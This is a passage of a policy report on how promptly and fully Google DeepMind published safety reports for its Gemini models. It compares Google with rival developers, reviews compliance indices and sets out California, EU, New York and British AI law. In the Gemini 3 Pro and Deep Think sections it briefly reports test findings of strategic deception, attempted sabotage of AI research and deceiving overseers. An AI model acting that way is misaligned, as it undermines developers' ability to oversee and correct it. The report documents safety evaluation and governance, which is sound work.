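The closest parallel is OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI told TIME that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the release, much as Google did, and it published its safety report after exactly the same delay as Google's first model card. But OpenAI's report was complete, while Google took another 12 days to publish its dangerous-capability results. Far fewer people were using Deep Research in the meantime, because OpenAI at first offered it only to subscribers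 on its most expensive plan. The delay also seems to have been an exception for OpenAI, which published safety reports on the same day for GPT-5 and other launches, whereas Google's delay followed from a policy that it stated openly and might have applied again.

OpenAI defended GPT-4.1 by saying it was not a frontier model. That is a better defence than calling a model experimental, because the Seoul definitions exclude models that are clearly behind the most advanced ones. Google could not have used that defence for a model it was advertising as the best available.

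Meta was more prompt than Google, publishing its Llama 4 card with the model, but the card had less substance. It described tests concerning weapons and cyber-attacks but gave conclusions without the scores behind them. This omission mattered more for Meta because it published the model's weights and could not withdraw them if the conclusions turned out to be wrong. xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments. If Google's 34-day delay broke commitment VII, xAI's breach was clearer, because TIME reported that it had published no safety report on Grok 4 about seven weeks after release.

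Google was somewhere in the middle among developers. That doesn't excuse it, because each company made its own promise, but the comparison helps show what counts as a reasonable delay. It would be unfair to expect Google to publish at launch if no developer could, but OpenAI usually could, which suggests that Google was late by choice.

### How Google scored on the White House commitments

The most thorough attempt to measure compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and based each one on a phrase from the text. They scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024.

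Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They agreed on 363 of these, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised. A zero can therefore mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work but did not publish it.

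Google met 23 of the 30 indicators, or 76.7%. That put it third, behind OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80.0%) and well above the average of 53.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The Forum may have helped its members comply, but it is at least as likely that the companies with the most safety staff are the ones that join.

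Google missed seven points. It met six of the seven indicators for public reporting, missing only the one for publishing the results of adversarial testing. It earned points for using internal and external red-teamers but not for covering all the risks that the White House had listed. It also got nothing for sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, because they had signed agreements to give the American AI Safety Institute access to their models. This may be a little harsh on Google, which had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. Two of these weak spots, publishing adversarial results and being open about work with governments, caused trouble for Google a few months later.

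The study cannot settle the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the researchers used evidence only up to 31 December 2024, 84 days before the model's release. Their method would also have missed much of the problem, because a company gets the same point for reporting its safety evaluations whether it publishes the report on launch day or three months later.

The total should also be read with caution because every indicator counts equally, so a watermark for images is worth as much as an outside test for dangerous capabilities. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for watermarking, in many cases because they made no models that produce sound or pictures. The researchers thought some promises, such as "protecting children", were too vague to score with confidence, and said ambiguous wording was a core source of their disagreements. Two people applying the same rubric disagreed on one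 judgement in four, so it is not surprising that Google and its critics read the same clauses differently.

The researchers mainly criticized the commitments rather than any company, noting that the White House had created no way to monitor compliance. The researchers suggested that signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they had done about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. If Google had been required to write such a report after Seoul, it would have needed to decide in advance what "experimental" meant and how to describe its work with governments.

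### Google's grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a broader index that covers safety practice in general, not only compliance with promises. For the latest edition, from July 2026, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators. They also sent the companies a survey, which Google DeepMind answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

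Google DeepMind came third with 2.01, a C. These are its grades beside those of the four other American companies:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
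| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

Google had also ranked third a year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published six weeks before the parliamentarians' letter. Google scored 1.76, a C-, and the institute announced the result under the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). The rise to 2.01 may reflect some improvement, but the institute added indicators and changed the panel between the two scores, so a difference of a quarter of a grade is weak evidence of it.

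Information sharing is Google's best area despite the complaint against it, because none of the area's ten indicators measures how soon a company publishes its safety results. One indicator covers the Seoul commitments, but it mainly records whether a company signed them and has a safety framework. The grading sheet lists Google's framework as published with "implementation in progress", although Google had told the institute in its survey response that it had fully implemented everything the framework required. The index contains no explanation for the difference, and a reader can't tell from it whether Google kept commitment VIII.

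The panel's comments on risk assessment are more relevant. Panelists placed Google slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI on the detail in its model cards and noted that it had "no formal audit" of its evaluations. They also thought paying outside testers limited their independence. Google replied in the survey that it checks testers for conflicts of interest and that payment never depends on their conclusions. Payment alone seems a weak objection, since few specialists will work unpaid for weeks. Google's role in reporting the testers' findings matters more, because it writes the published summary and has the final say over it.

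The index also partly reflects the institute's views. One indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and another rewards them for endorsing a statement the institute organised that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could keep all its promises and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. The order of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades, because the White House study used different methods and evidence and also placed Google third, behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman's informal estimate was much the same.

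In one respect, the 2026 index contains a more serious charge than the parliamentarians' letter. A reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened theirs too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. In Seoul commitment IV, companies promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within their own limits. Weakening the policy meant to carry out that promise makes a future breach easier but is not itself a breach, and no one has shown that Google has released a model that commitment IV required it to hold back.

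## Has Google's safety reporting changed since the letter?

Google now publishes its safety documents much sooner. It had a model card ready on the day it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and again when it opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public in October 2026, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro went 22 days without one. Google has improved less at disclosing who tests its models. For Gemini 3 Pro, it published outside testers' findings but left their names out of the safety report.

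The letter cannot have caused all of these changes. On 1 August 2025, four weeks before the parliamentarians published it, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with a 20-page model card that already contained the dangerous-capability results. The press criticism in April, PauseAI's protest in June, and new legal duties in California and the European Union may have had some influence.

### The record, release by release

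In this table, "first outside access" means the first use by customers or partners, not testers. A dash means a date or detail has not been established, though the document may still exist.

| Model | First outside access | Public release | Model card | Safety report | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | — | 1 August 2025, to subscribers | 1 August 2025 | Included in the card | Not named; still testing at release |
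| Gemini 3 Pro | — | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 | Not named in the report; tested an earlier version |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | — | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | — | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | Tested for weapons, cyber-attacks and manipulation; names — |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | — | — | — |
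| Gemini 4 Neon | — | 18 November 2026 | — | — | — |

Most of the card dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index that gives only the latest date for each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, so the index does not show that the first card appeared on 16 April, three weeks late. The index is still good evidence for the later models, because a card that Google last updated on release day must have existed by then.

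Carbon and Neon count neither for nor against Google. The index had no card for Carbon on 5 November, but only selected partners could use the model then. Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers five days later, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The date for Neon comes from *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (November 2026).

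Between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, Google mostly released smaller and cheaper "Flash" models. These also have model cards, but a reader may need more than one card to learn about a single model. For the known limitations and acceptable uses of the August 2026 model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which came out three weeks earlier. This is a mild version of Kevin Bankston's worry in 2025 about variants without a full report of their own, though it avoids repetition and the models may well be similar.

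### Deep Think: prompt results, unfinished tests

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) disclosed a more serious finding than any the company had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the time, reaching that level meant that a model could substantially increase the ability of an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties.

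Much of the evidence came from 15 experts, seven of them from outside Google, who worked through attack scenarios with the model. Google asked them how much the model would raise an attack's chance of success and how much time it would save the attacker. They estimated that the model was substantially more useful than searching the web for some steps. Before releasing the model, Google added safeguards and wrote a safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed. By November, Google DeepMind had concluded that Deep Think was below the critical level after all.

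This is roughly how such a policy should work. Google treated an uncertain result as a bad one and told the public on the first day. It had taken 34 days to disclose a less worrying result about cyber-attacks for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

However, Google had only interim results from the outside testers on weapons and cyber-attacks, and their tests for deception were still under way. Google's confidence that the model could not deceive its overseers well enough to be dangerous came from its own tests. It also described the outside groups' work as "similar to an external audit", which seems generous, because financial auditors sign their opinion and finish before a company publishes its audited accounts. Google did not repeat the comparison in its report on Gemini 3 Pro.

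### Gemini 3 Pro: earlier tests, missing names

Outside groups tested Gemini 3 Pro early enough to affect its release. They examined what Google DeepMind called a "similar earlier version" of the model, and the company used their findings in judging that the model had not reached a critical level. By contrast, the groups whose work Google summarised in June 2025 had tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that appeared six weeks after that model's public release. Google still gave no dates for the Gemini 3 Pro tests, and readers must trust its assurance that the final version was not materially more capable than the one tested.

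The findings themselves were fuller than in June:

- **Chemical and biological weapons.** The model might save time for people with technical training, but it gave others little help and sometimes hindered them.
- **Radiological and nuclear weapons.** Testers rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.
- **Cyber-attacks.** It did some well-defined tasks faster than people but had more trouble with hard ones.
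- **Extremism and harm to democracy.** About 75,000 prompts produced a low rate of overtly harmful answers.
- **Sabotage of AI research.** It was better at this than earlier Gemini models, but it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.
- **Deception.** It showed a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

Including the findings on extremism and democracy was progress, because Google had left them out of its June report. The company also published the result on deception, though this might have hurt its image. Google's own specialists judged that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at hiding what it did or at understanding its situation.

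That judgement may be right, but the safety report did not identify the testers, so readers could not ask them whether they agreed. The report named only one outside group for a trial, Panoplia Laboratories, which studied whether AI models help novices with laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. That trial, which the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, not the new model.

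The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the Gemini 3 documents, could not understand why Google withheld the testers' names, and he hoped that they included government institutes. He suggested that known testers could confirm the basic facts on release day, say that they had no alarming concerns, and publish detailed reports later. This seems a practical way to handle deadlines, because a tester may need months to write up its work properly but very little time to confirm that it had the model for three weeks before launch and that the company has described its findings fairly.

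Some of the testers' names appeared elsewhere. On 11 December 2025, 23 days after Gemini 3's release, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. Google had given TIME the same three names for Gemini 2.5 Pro in August. Readers could also learn from an MP's question to ministers that UK AISI had seen Gemini 3 early. Before the letter, they could not have learned this about Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they still could not learn from the safety report which group had done which test.

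### How Google released Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced Argon in two stages. On 30 September 2026 it gave the model to selected cyber security specialists through the Fairwind Program. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding the model from the public for the time being. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the specialists could use it without the usual guardrails. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

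Google opened the model to everyone 13 days later, on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The index lists the model card under the same date. That day Google also published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on its approach to the model's safety.

Google was also more open about government involvement than it had been in 2025. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on the day of the limited release that the company was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. The public therefore knew of a government role almost two weeks before anyone could use the model freely. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public did not learn of one until five months after the release. The news about Argon did not include what US officials tested or found.

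UK AISI may also have tested Argon, but Narayan told Parliament about the institute's early access more than two months before the model appeared.

Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon is more than 90 pages long, compared with 25 for Gemini 3 Pro. It has a general section on independent external testing and another on work with other third parties. The parts on weapons, cyber-attacks and manipulation also have their own sections on outside tests, but the assessment of critical levels for loss of control, which means a model acting against its developers' wishes, does not. The general section may cover this, but the omission is strange because the most striking outside findings about Gemini 3 Pro concerned sabotage and deception.

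Google found that Argon did not significantly accelerate AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. Only Google's conclusions in the Argon report, on page 31 for weapons and page 39 for cyber-attacks, can settle whether the model reached the critical levels in those areas. Google can release a model that has reached a critical level, so the public release does not by itself show that Argon stayed below them. The report's long treatment of safeguards does not show that Argon reached one either, since Google had added safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

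### Is limited access another "experimental" release?

As with Argon, Google released Carbon to selected defenders first, on 28 October, and to the public 13 days later, on 10 November. In both cases, people outside the company were using a frontier model before it had a card in Google's index, which seems similar to what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The resemblance is mostly superficial. The 2025 "experimental" model was open to the public, but in 2026 Google initially chose who could use Argon, and the safety documents were out by the time anyone else could. Giving only vetted specialists access to a model also doesn't count as deployment under the definition the parliamentarians had asked for.

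The "experimental" stage also had no fixed end. Google's index contains no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and according to a footnote, Google released that model "as an experimental model only". Google's policy was to write the card at the production launch, so a model without a production launch never got one. The limited stages for Argon and Carbon each lasted less than two weeks.

Another, better reason for the delay is that a model good at finding software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers, so it makes sense to give defenders a head start. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google also planned to use Carbon's limited stage to collect feedback and improve its guardrails. But the head start is only thirteen days, which may be enough time to find a flaw in hospital software, though many hospitals will take longer than that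 to install the fix.

Limited access has its own risks, because a vetted user with an unguarded model can do more damage than an ordinary customer with a guarded one, and so can a thief who steals that user's account. It is therefore important that Google finish its severe-risk tests before the limited release, not just before the public one. Google deployed Argon on 30 September, as its own framework defines deployment, and commitment I of the Seoul text required it to have assessed the risks by then.

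The arrangement would become a problem if the group of early users kept growing. Google told Mills that when it widened access to Argon, paying subscribers would get it first. If a company opened a model to millions of subscribers, called this a limited release and published its safety report a month later, it would recreate the 2025 dispute. A sensible test of whether a release is limited is whether the company has vetted the users. Anyone can pay to subscribe, so a release to subscribers should count as public.

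### The three demands, a year later

| What the letter asked for | What Google has done | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of "deployment" that covers any model the public can use | Adopted a wider definition in April 2026 | Yes |
| A specific timeline for publishing safety reports | Published model cards on release day for its main models up to Argon | In practice, but not as a promise |
| The names of government and other outside testers for each model, with dates | Named some testers of Gemini 3, without dates | In part |

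The definition is the clearest success, although it does less than the signatories may have hoped. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind wrote that it runs its early-warning tests for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. An experimental release to the public would clearly qualify. But the rule only governs when Google tests a model, so the company could follow it exactly and still delay publishing the results.

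Google has recently published its model cards promptly, but it does not appear to have published a schedule for them. This matters because, without one, Google could return to its early 2025 practice without breaking a public promise if a rival were about to launch a better model. Its recent promptness is good evidence of what it now regards as normal, but weaker evidence of what it would do under pressure.

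Naming testers should be the easiest request to satisfy, since Google has already twice named some of them without harm. The testing dates matter more, because readers need them to tell whether a tester could have influenced the release, as the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators in autumn 2026

Two of Google's rivals have since gone beyond naming their testers. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, the non-profit evaluator, had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI (November 2026) announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four "embedded" assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two are known for studying how models work internally.

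| | Google, for Gemini 3 Pro | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Not named in the safety report | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | To an earlier version of the model | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who publishes the findings | Google, in summary | METR | Each assessor |
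| What the company can change | Google writes the summary | It can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

The right to publish is probably the most valuable difference. When Google summarises an evaluator's work, readers see what the company considers important and cannot tell what it left out. An evaluator that publishes under its own name can disagree publicly and has its own reputation to protect.

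Testers who can only question a model cannot find out whether Google finished its severe-risk tests before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone with an employee's access to the company might be able to look up the dates. They could also watch how staff use a model before its launch, a stage the letter's demands do not cover. Tulsee Doshi told Mills that Google employees had been using Argon for weeks before 30 September.

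Neither arrangement is a complete answer. Both are voluntary, and both were less than two months old in early December. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so much depends on one organisation. OpenAI's right to request delays could again mean that a report appears after a launch, too late to inform people who start using the model on the first day.

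They do show that a leading developer can let named outsiders examine its work and publish what they find. Apollo Research, which already tests Google's models, would be a candidate to do this for Google.

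## Which of these promises are now law?

Google does not appear to have published a timetable for its safety reports, but California law has imposed one since 1 January 2026. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its severe-risk assessments by the day of release and disclose how much outsiders were involved in them. The European Union requires the testing itself, although most of the results go to a regulator rather than the public. Britain, whose parliamentarians complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro, has no law requiring either the testing or the summaries.

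| What Google promised | Legal duty in California? | Legal duty in the EU? | Legal duty in Britain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To assess severe risks before release | As far as its own framework requires | Yes | No |
| To publish the results | Yes, in summary, by release day | Not directly; the code asks for a summary in some cases | No |
| To explain outsiders' part in testing | Yes, but without names | Under the code, to the regulator | No |
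| To hold back a model that is too dangerous | As far as its own framework requires | The regulator can order a withdrawal | No |

### California: a summary by release day

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a month after the parliamentarians' letter. He had vetoed a broader bill the year before, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower", with a "very light-touch approach". Legislators thought voluntary promises were not enough. They wrote in the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

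The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which plainly include Google. Before or at the moment of deployment, these companies must publish a transparency report. It gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions, and summarises:

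- the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- whatever else the company did to follow its safety framework for that model.

A model card can serve as the report, and the act sets no minimum length.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition omits harmful manipulation, one of the four areas in Google's framework. It also seems to omit help for a human hacker, because the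 clause on cyber-attacks applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

California law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they set danger thresholds, use third parties to assess risks and review the evidence before deployment. This gives legal force to much of what Google promised in Seoul commitments II to VI, but the law does not prescribe any tests, and Google still writes the framework. Its promise to involve outside experts "as needed" is still just as hard to break. Google can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

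The act is stricter about secrecy than the Seoul text. A developer may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security, but it must normally describe what it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. The act also covers models the public has never used. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This partly answers Zach Stein-Perlman's objection that most of the danger lies in internal use, but the summaries are confidential.

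Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Alphabet takes in that much in less than two minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to delay a launch. The prospect of a public lawsuit may matter more, and so may the act's protection for safety staff who report violations. An employee who knew that Google had skipped a test its framework required could tell the attorney general, and Google could not lawfully retaliate.

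### The European Union: a report for the regulator

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

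The details are in a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it gives a company a simple way to show that it is obeying the act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Yoshua Bengio, who had praised the Seoul commitments, chaired one of the working groups listed at the front of that chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

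Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the code, which Meta had refused to do. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that the act and the code still risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Walker objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The last two objections apply to safety reports, because a report due before release can delay a launch and may reveal how a company builds its models.

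Google's signature on the code means more than the one it gave in Seoul because the code is backed by law. If Google abandoned it, the company would still have to show the Commission that it met Article 55 in some other way.

Before releasing a model, signatories write a safety framework that sets out what triggers an evaluation, how they will reduce risks and who is responsible, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For each model, they also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. It covers the risks they identified, their analysis and their safeguards. The law firm BCLP explains that the report is due before they place the model on the market. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more working days to submit the full report if it provides an interim one.

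The code also goes further than California on outside testing. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test the model unless they can show that it is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). This requires more of Google than its promise in Seoul, which was only to consider outside results "as appropriate".

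The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of their framework and model reports only if, and to the extent, needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information. A regulator can ask follow-up questions and compare different companies' reports, which is probably more useful for safety than a public summary. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether the regulator has done this.

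The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Alphabet would be more than $10 billion. SB 53 gives no one in California a comparable power to take a model off the market.

### New York and the threat of a federal override

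New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), finds that the amended law closely follows SB 53.

New York's law will require a developer to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model or a heavily revised version of an old one, and the computing threshold is the same as California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The report will be Google's main duty under the law, and a familiar one. As in California, the largest developers have the most duties, including publishing and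 following a safety framework (Davis Polk).

New York's law differs most from California's in what happens after a release. New York will give developers 72 hours to disclose a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That power could matter more than the deadline, because officials may be able to settle some details without returning to the legislature.

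Federal action does not appear to have displaced either law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override one, and SB 53 expressly gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. Members of Congress have circulated at least two drafts that would do this:

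- In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A safety group objected that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
- By September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, but would also impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

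Overriding SB 53 would therefore not necessarily leave Google with fewer obligations. A federal power to block a release would be much stronger than anything in the two state laws. But if Congress overrode those laws without replacing their reporting rules, Google's launch-day reports would again be voluntary in the United States.

### Britain: a promise of law, then a delay

The Labour Party's June 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won the election in July, but that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation, committed ministers only to "seek to establish" suitable legislation. No bill followed. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed AI regulation by at least another year to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The parliamentarians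 therefore had no British law to cite when they wrote to Demis Hassabis that August.

Ministers kept the possibility of further AI regulation open into the autumn of 2026. "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient," a government spokesperson said in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the government wanted to lead on regulation but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

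The closest thing to a frontier AI law is the clause that ministers tabled for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Smith explains that it would reach AI developers indirectly, because the bill could cover them as critical suppliers if an energy company or data centre relied on their models. Smith sees a broad power, but Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim, to help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats. Ministers would still have to consult industry and make secondary legislation. Neither account mentions a duty to publish safety results.

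In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for much more. It identified gaps including the lack of statutory powers to access models, of safety evidence before release, and of powers to restrict or halt deployment. It thought Britain might need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, as well as narrower laws and an international convention.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new frontier AI law on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI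 risks go away*). Officials also feared that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

The worry about access has some basis. Smith cites GovAI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must have caused its delays. The EU has one of the strictest AI laws in the world, and its figure was only four percentage points higher. That suggests regulation can slow access without ending it, though a company might be more willing to leave Britain than the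 much larger EU market.

The argument is also weaker against a duty to publish than against a duty to test. The parliamentarians mostly wanted information, and Google already has to prepare much of it for California. A British law requiring Google to publish the same summary on the same day would add very little work, so Google seems to have little reason to withdraw a model over it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro under the new rules

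None of these laws applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules. But suppose the Californian and European rules had been fully in force, and Google had offered the model in both places on day 0 and kept to the same timetable.

| Due on day 0 | Who would have received it | When Google published something similar |
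|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and restrictions (California) | The public | Day 22 |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results (California) | The public | Day 34 |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement (California) | The public | Day 34 in a phrase, about day 90 in detail |
| Report on systemic risks and safeguards, or an interim version (EU code) | The AI Office | Partly on day 34, more fully about day 90 |
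| Results of independent outside tests, or an excuse for having none (EU code) | The AI Office | About day 90, for a version released on day 42 |

Google would probably have been in breach of California's law, SB 53, from day 0 until day 34. The model card it published in April, on day 22, would not have been enough, because it contained no results from the dangerous-capability tests. However, SB 53 would have required nothing if Google used fewer than 10^26 operations to train the model, and Google has not disclosed the total.

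Even a report published on time might have left out the most important finding, that the model had crossed Google's alert threshold for help with cyber-attacks. That threshold measures how much a model helps human attackers, while California's definition seems to cover only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful supervision. Google could therefore have argued for publishing its results on weapons and omitting the cyber warning.

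The report would, however, have helped to settle whether Google finished its severe-risk tests before the release. On the day of release, Google would have had to summarise whatever assessments it had done under its framework. If it was relying on its results for Gemini 2.0, an honest summary would have shown that. Google would also have had to disclose the extent of outside involvement, even if there had been none yet, but it would not have had to name UK AISI.

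In Europe, Google would have had the most trouble with the outside tests. It could hardly have called the model "similarly safe" to an older one while advertising it as a large advance. It would also have struggled to argue that it could not find an evaluator, since it found several within weeks. The AI Office would therefore have had good grounds to object, though the public might still have seen nothing on the day of release.

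### Would the "experimental" label have helped?

The "experimental" label would have given Google a better argument under California's SB 53 than it does under the White House or Seoul commitments. The law counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. But it excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", and Google said it released the experimental version to collect feedback and improve the model.

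The argument would probably have failed. Hundreds of millions of people could use the model for whatever they liked, and few of them were trying to evaluate it. If asking users for feedback were enough to make a release an evaluation, almost no release would count as deployment. Still, the act does not specify whether the company's purpose or the user's matters, and a lawyer could use that ambiguity in Google's defense.

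The label would have been less useful in Europe. The AI Act covers models that a company supplies for use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but the free public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was already on the market.

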